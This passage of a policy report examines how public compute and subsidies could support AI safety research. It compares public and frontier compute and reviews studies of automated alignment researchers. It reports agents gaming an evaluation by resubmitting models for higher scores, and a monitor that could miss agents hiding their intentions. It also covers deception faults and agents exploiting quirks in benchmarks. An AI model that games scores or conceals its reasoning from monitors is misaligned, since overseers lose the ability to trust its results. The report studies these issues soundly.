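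Jensen and colleagues analyse price cuts on all of a developer's compute, not a subsidy for safety compute only. They suggest that later research could examine contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for a discount. Their equations can be extended to a safety-only subsidy by giving safety compute a different price from other compute.

If the funder halves the price of safety compute alone and can verify its use, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise from 19 to 22.6 with θ = 1.5 and the other values as before. Halving the price of all compute reduced them to 17.5. With θ = 0.5, the safety subsidy raises the odds to about 24. For identical developers, the threshold that determined whether a general price cut was harmful no longer matters, because the subsidy makes safety cheaper relative to performance.

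Performance compute still increases, by about 14% when θ = 1.5, so a funder could not rely on safety research to slow capabilities down. This is because winning a safer race is more attractive, and a developer with better protection can push performance further. Safety compute increases by 72%, which more than compensates for the extra performance compute.

A fixed grant works differently from a discount on every unit. In the model, developers can buy as much compute as they want at the going price. If a funder gives a developer less safety compute than the developer already uses, the developer cuts its own purchases by the amount of the grant and keeps the money, so the grant's additionality is zero. If the supply of chips is fixed, as in the 100-unit example, the freed compute goes into capability, which is worse for safety.

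In that example, the safety equation with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1.5 and no reaction from rivals implies that a fully additional grant of 5 units raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by 22%. Full substitution lowers them by 4%, because capability compute grows from 90 to 95. If the lab always spends a tenth of its compute on safety, the earmarked grant becomes a general subsidy and the odds fall by about 1%. The grant leaves the odds unchanged when about one seventh of it is additional. On these assumptions, a funder could accept a good deal of substitution and still improve safety, though most of its money would be wasted.

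### Later models

Researchers have since added features to these models that bear on who should receive a subsidy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several of the models, including that of Jensen and colleagues. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This gives some support to the idea that helping a weaker developer catch up can be harmful. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. They can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and slowing down together is harder when their capabilities are hidden.

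The paper's contribution is to separate three reasons developers race: impatience, the harm they impose on others, and the contest for the prize. It holds each developer's division of research fixed, so it is not designed to show how a lab reallocates compute after a grant.

Safety may not be mainly a cost to the developer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, and will pay its provider more for a safer one. Competition among those companies generally increases the provider's investment in safety. A subsidy raises safety investment and profits but needs public money. Audits and fines raise safety investment without that expense, but reduce profits and may slow adoption. If customers can recognise a safer model, a government may get more from audits that inform them than from free chips. Such audits are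 less likely to help prevent disasters that mostly harm non-customers.

The most direct revision is in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which adds serving customers as a third use of compute, alongside safety and capability research. Taking the extra safety compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better models. The lab should take the compute from customers if they would gain a lot when it finishes its frontier work. Otherwise, it should take some from capability research as well.

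In Gan's baseline, shifting compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk at full speed is lower. These figures depend on the paper's assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, for which there is little evidence. In the substitution example, a lab that withdraws 5 units of its own compute from safety might use them to serve customers. The grant would then subsidise the lab's sales without directly speeding up capability research. A funder that could not prevent all substitution might still limit the harm by capping the lab's capability compute at its previous 90 units.

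## How public compute compares with the frontier

Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public machine, could perform about 6.8 × 10^25 operations in a year if all 5,448 of its chips ran throughout. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. If nobody else used it, Isambard-AI could therefore train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about three and a half months, but one on the scale of Grok 4 would take more than seven years. Most safety research needs far less computing power than training either model.

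### Programmes and frontier clusters in common units

The table below converts each system to H100s running continuously. At 40% utilisation, each GPU-hour yields about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP, so Isambard-AI's 47.7 million GPU-hours a year come to

47.7 × 10^6 × 1.42 × 10^18 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, as the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. OpenAI's total is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Lux and Solstice, described later in this section, are US Department of Energy systems, one newly opened and one planned.

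| Programme or system | H100s running continuously | H100-hours a year | FLOP a year | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project cloud credits, if spent in one year | 260 | 2.2 million | 3.2 × 10^24 | Up to £5 million, once |
| Federal machines on NAIRR's list, September 2025 | 1,650 | 14.5 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | $7 million a year for the operations centre, with nothing for hardware |
| Nvidia's UK donation | 1,900 | 16.7 million | 2.4 × 10^25 | $50 million a year |
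| Lux, the government's half | 4,000 | 35 million | 5.0 × 10^25 | Shared with AMD |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 47.7 million | 6.8 × 10^25 | £225 million, including five years of operation |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 1.75 billion | 2.5 × 10^27 | $7 billion for hardware |
| Solstice (planned) | 250,000 | 2.2 billion | 3.1 × 10^27 | At least $6 billion for the first phase of a centre this size |
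| All of OpenAI's compute, 2025 | 1.7 million | 14.9 billion | 2.1 × 10^28 | No comparable figure |

Some of the figures for public compute are overestimates. NAIRR's users share the federal machines with other scientists, and the rows for Isambard-AI and Colossus assume no downtime. The table values the credits and the donation at $3 an hour. It leaves out CalCompute, which has no budget, and the EU's AI factories, because converting €2.6 billion of spending into a number of chips would require an inventory of 19 sites.

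The difference in spending is even larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. Nvidia's $50 million a year is about 0.007% of that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $50 million every 11 hours.

These totals exaggerate the disadvantage of outside safety researchers, because frontier developers use most of their compute to serve customers and build products. A fairer comparison is with the compute developers use for safety. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used half of its 2025 compute for research and development. If 6% of that half went to safety, the share Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026, OpenAI's safety researchers would have had the equivalent of about 51,000 H100s. That is 27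 times what Nvidia's donation would provide and about nine times all of Isambard-AI. The estimate combines figures from two companies and two years, so it is reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

### The public share of AI supercomputing

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's known AI supercomputing. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems that operated between 2019 and early 2025. When it opened, each system had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The public sector's share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The remainder belonged to joint projects.

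Companies spent much more than the public sector during this time, and the performance of their leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public systems. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. If both growth rates continued, that figure would have fallen to about 12% by November 2026.

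The survey covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments disclose more about their machines than companies do, so the real public share is probably smaller than 15%. However, Pilz and colleagues classify machines by owner, and public researchers can rent time on private ones. Nvidia's donation, similarly, would add to the compute that British safety researchers can use without changing the public share.

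Britain's plan to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030 would not close the gap either. Isambard-AI and Dawn together had about 3% of the performance of Colossus in March 2025, if a Dawn chip counts as an H100. Twenty times their capacity would be about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine in 2030 will reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so the expanded AIRR would have less than 1% of its performance. The projected machine would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues doubt that one site could get that much power, though companies could spread a training run across several sites.

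### The Department of Energy's new machines

In October 2025 the US government announced two Nvidia systems for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives their combined speed as up to 2,200 exaFLOPS at 4-bit precision, or 20,000 teraFLOP/s per chip. The speed at 16 bits is a quarter of that, and it should be halved again because the figure appears to assume a mode that skips half the arithmetic. Each chip would then be about as fast as 2.5 H100s, making Solstice somewhat faster than Colossus was in March 2025.

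Neither machine seems to be in use yet. The department expected Equinox in 2026, but *Genesis Mission*, a page from ALCF, the Argonne computing centre that will help to deploy both machines, describes them as still in early development. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies how they might finance and build a 100,000-GPU centre, with Nvidia as the supplier. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. The centre may be Solstice under another name, since the laboratory, supplier and number of GPUs match, but Smith does not connect the two.

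Investors who put up $6 billion will want something in return, possibly computing time. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, already has such an arrangement. It opened in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AMD chips. AMD paid part of the cost and will get about half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. With eight chips to a node, the government's half is 14 million GPU-hours a year, or about 35 million H100-hours.

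The government's share is for the White House's Genesis Mission. The first projects on Lux will design fusion plants, develop materials for manufacturing and forecast river flows, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Genesis has started 297 projects in energy, physical sciences, national security, space, health and biology, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. AI safety is not on that list, although ALCF says one Genesis consortium is developing evaluation and safety tools for scientific AI. NVIDIA (2025) says the Argonne systems are for public researchers, mainly for work in security, science and energy.

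Who gets access to Solstice will matter as much as when it opens. Argonne has asked how a consortium of universities and medical centres might use the new centre. In reply, CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centres, warned that even a technically excellent machine will serve the country badly if the process for getting access is slow or opaque.

A finished Solstice would make the American programme much larger than the British one, but it would not return the public sector to the frontier. The performance of the leading machines has doubled every nine months. On that trend, the leading machine in November 2026 would have the equivalent of about 940,000 H100s. Solstice would have roughly a quarter of that performance, close to where El Capitan stood relative to the leader in early 2025. Reserving even a small share of Solstice for safety research would make a difference. One per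 cent would supply about 22 million H100-hours a year, more than Nvidia's British donation converted at $3 an hour.

### Which safety research fits

The next table compares the compute used in different kinds of safety research with public programmes' awards. Most of the research figures come from studies described earlier. The AIRR's smallest award, Gateway, is limited to 10,000 GPU-hours. The largest award in the AIRR's summer 2026 call was 1.4 million GPU-hours.

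| Work | Compute needed | Is a public allocation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning faulty models and auditing them | About 540 GPU-hours | Yes, through Gateway |
| Training transcoders on a 4-billion-parameter model | Up to 1,000 GPU-hours | Yes, through Gateway |
| Running a 400-billion-parameter open model for a month | About 8,600 GPU-hours | Yes, through Gateway |
| Pretraining four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters | 25,000 to 80,000 GPU-hours | Yes, with a larger award |
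| Pretraining two models of 70 billion parameters | About 825,000 GPU-hours | Only with one of the largest awards |
| One training run the size of Grok 4's | 350 million GPU-hours | No |
| Testing a proprietary model through an interface | About $2,400 to $30,000 in fees | No, because the project needs credits and permission |

The month on a very large open model assumes 12 chips, or three of Isambard-AI's nodes. For the 70-billion-parameter models, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes

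6 × 70 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 413,000 GPU-hours each. A team with the largest British award could therefore repeat a simple version of the experiment by Tice and colleagues at ten times the original size, with one altered model and one baseline. It could not afford all four versions.

Most of the research in the table fits on public machines because safety researchers usually study a finished model or a small one. The main exception is work on how frontier models acquire their behaviour during training. Outsiders can't repeat a frontier training run on any public machine that exists or is planned. In a year, Solstice could complete about six runs the size of Grok 4's, but no safety project is likely to get even one sixth of the machine for a year.

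### Automated researchers

These estimates assume that people design and run the experiments, which limits how many GPU-hours the field can use. AI agents could raise that limit considerably. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that correct ten known faults, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

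For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a separate Claude model that checked it against the rules. The agent then trained an open-weight model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one H200. The agents could read one another's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data.

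Each method's score depended on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

Chen and colleagues combined these with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it made no progress on one benchmark, its geometric mean would be zero.

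Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then ran audits in which another model generated new situations and tried to provoke the fault over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better than the originals in almost all of these audits.

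Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, they closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the six people who tried it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

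The methods may considerably reduce capability (a "safety tax"). Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the general capability check because its 200 questions were too few to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues describe capability as largely preserved, but this is more accurate for mathematics and general knowledge than for following instructions.

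Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from a flagged attempt. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it might miss an agent that hid its intentions better.

### What automation does to demand for compute

Chen and colleagues do not give a total cost, but the main parts are easy to estimate. At half an hour each, 1,601 attempts would take about 800 H200-hours of training, worth roughly $2,400 at the August H100 price. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960 per fault, or $9,600 for all ten. These estimates exclude scoring, audits, repeat runs and a larger experiment in which 24 agents spent a week on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

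At this scale, public compute could support a lot of automated research. A team of five agents with one GPU each uses at most 240 GPU-hours in 48 hours. A Gateway award would cover about 40 such runs, and Nvidia's donation would cover about 70,000 a year. But the agents would cost $960 per run, or $67 million for all 70,000, which is more than the donated compute. A funder would therefore have to pay for a model as well as the chips, unless researchers ran an open-weight model on the public machine. That would use some of the GPU-hours, and the model might be a worse researcher.

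Harder problems would need more compute per attempt. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, so a researcher might need many long runs to observe one reliably, and a half-hour experiment would be of little use.

People also have to check the results, and more chips do not help with that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong case that a model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Much of alignment research has no clear test of success, so people and agents could overlook the same systematic errors. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults that already had benchmarks. Their results are good evidence that agents can improve a measured score, but much weaker evidence about areas of safety research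 with no agreed measure.

### Whether findings on small models carry over

A public allocation is more useful if findings from small models also hold for the large ones people use. The most encouraging evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had worked on and found that the improvement persisted for all ten faults.

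An earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had a less encouraging result. Nine Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for people trying to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was how far training closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. With a strong model of four billion parameters, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of $18,000 for inference and training.

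When Anthropic applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The method also transferred unevenly, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in coding. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one method on Sonnet 4 and used simple scoring, so a better trial might have succeeded. But it also thinks agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with. Human researchers can do this too, but an agent that tries hundreds of variations has more opportunities.

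The two findings are compatible. A model 4.7 times larger than one with two billion parameters is still small, whereas going from seven billion to 400 billion is a 57-fold increase. Agents in the later study also had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on only one, the results did not generalise, which suggests that an experiment's design, as well as its size, affects transfer.

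Small models can also lead researchers to underestimate an effect. In the pretraining experiment by Minder and colleagues, starting early helped far more at the larger scale. Testing for a trend across several model sizes would help, but the compute required rises quickly. If researchers increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, a model 4.7 times larger takes about 22 times as much compute to pretrain. Fine-tuning it on a fixed set of examples takes only about 4.7 times as much. A funder could reserve some large awards for repeating promising small studies, which would usually be a better use of 400,000 GPU-hours than testing another new idea at one size.

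Chen and colleagues also tried working on a large model directly. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison is biased in the agent's favour because it had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. The result shows what researchers can do with access to a large model, but not that methods found on small models transfer, because the agent searched on the large model itself. A grant of GPU-hours would not have given an outside group access to that early version of Opus.

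### Access to the models

Even a government institute with its own experts and a national supercomputer can lose access to the models it wants to test. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic to keep Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI to keep GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from Britain's AI Security Institute. All three models were released on 22 September 2026. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published.

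The restriction did not cover every model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro. In October the AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, but The Indian Express notes that he did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether the institute had obtained every one it missed in September. More chips at Bristol would not have given it access to the missing models.

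University researchers who are awarded credits or accounts do not always get permission to use them. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or compute, including the NAIRR pilot. In eight or nine, the terms did not establish a clear path from the award to the intended use without further action by the university. Seven programmes reported no measure of use or results. The evidence is tentative because AI models helped to classify the programmes, and their two sets of answers often disagreed about whether a path was clear. Lavinda also reports that a university had given her no substantive answer 18 days after she asked for approval to use 25 free accounts.

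Researchers can avoid some of these obstacles by studying open-weight models on public machines. Argonne's computing centre already runs a range of language models for scientists, and the National Deep Inference Fabric aims to give researchers access to the internal computations of large open models. A finding about a widely used open model is valuable even if it doesn't apply to other models. But to learn whether a proprietary model has a fault found in an open one, an outside researcher still needs the developer's permission to test it, and usually the developer's help to find out how training produced the fault.
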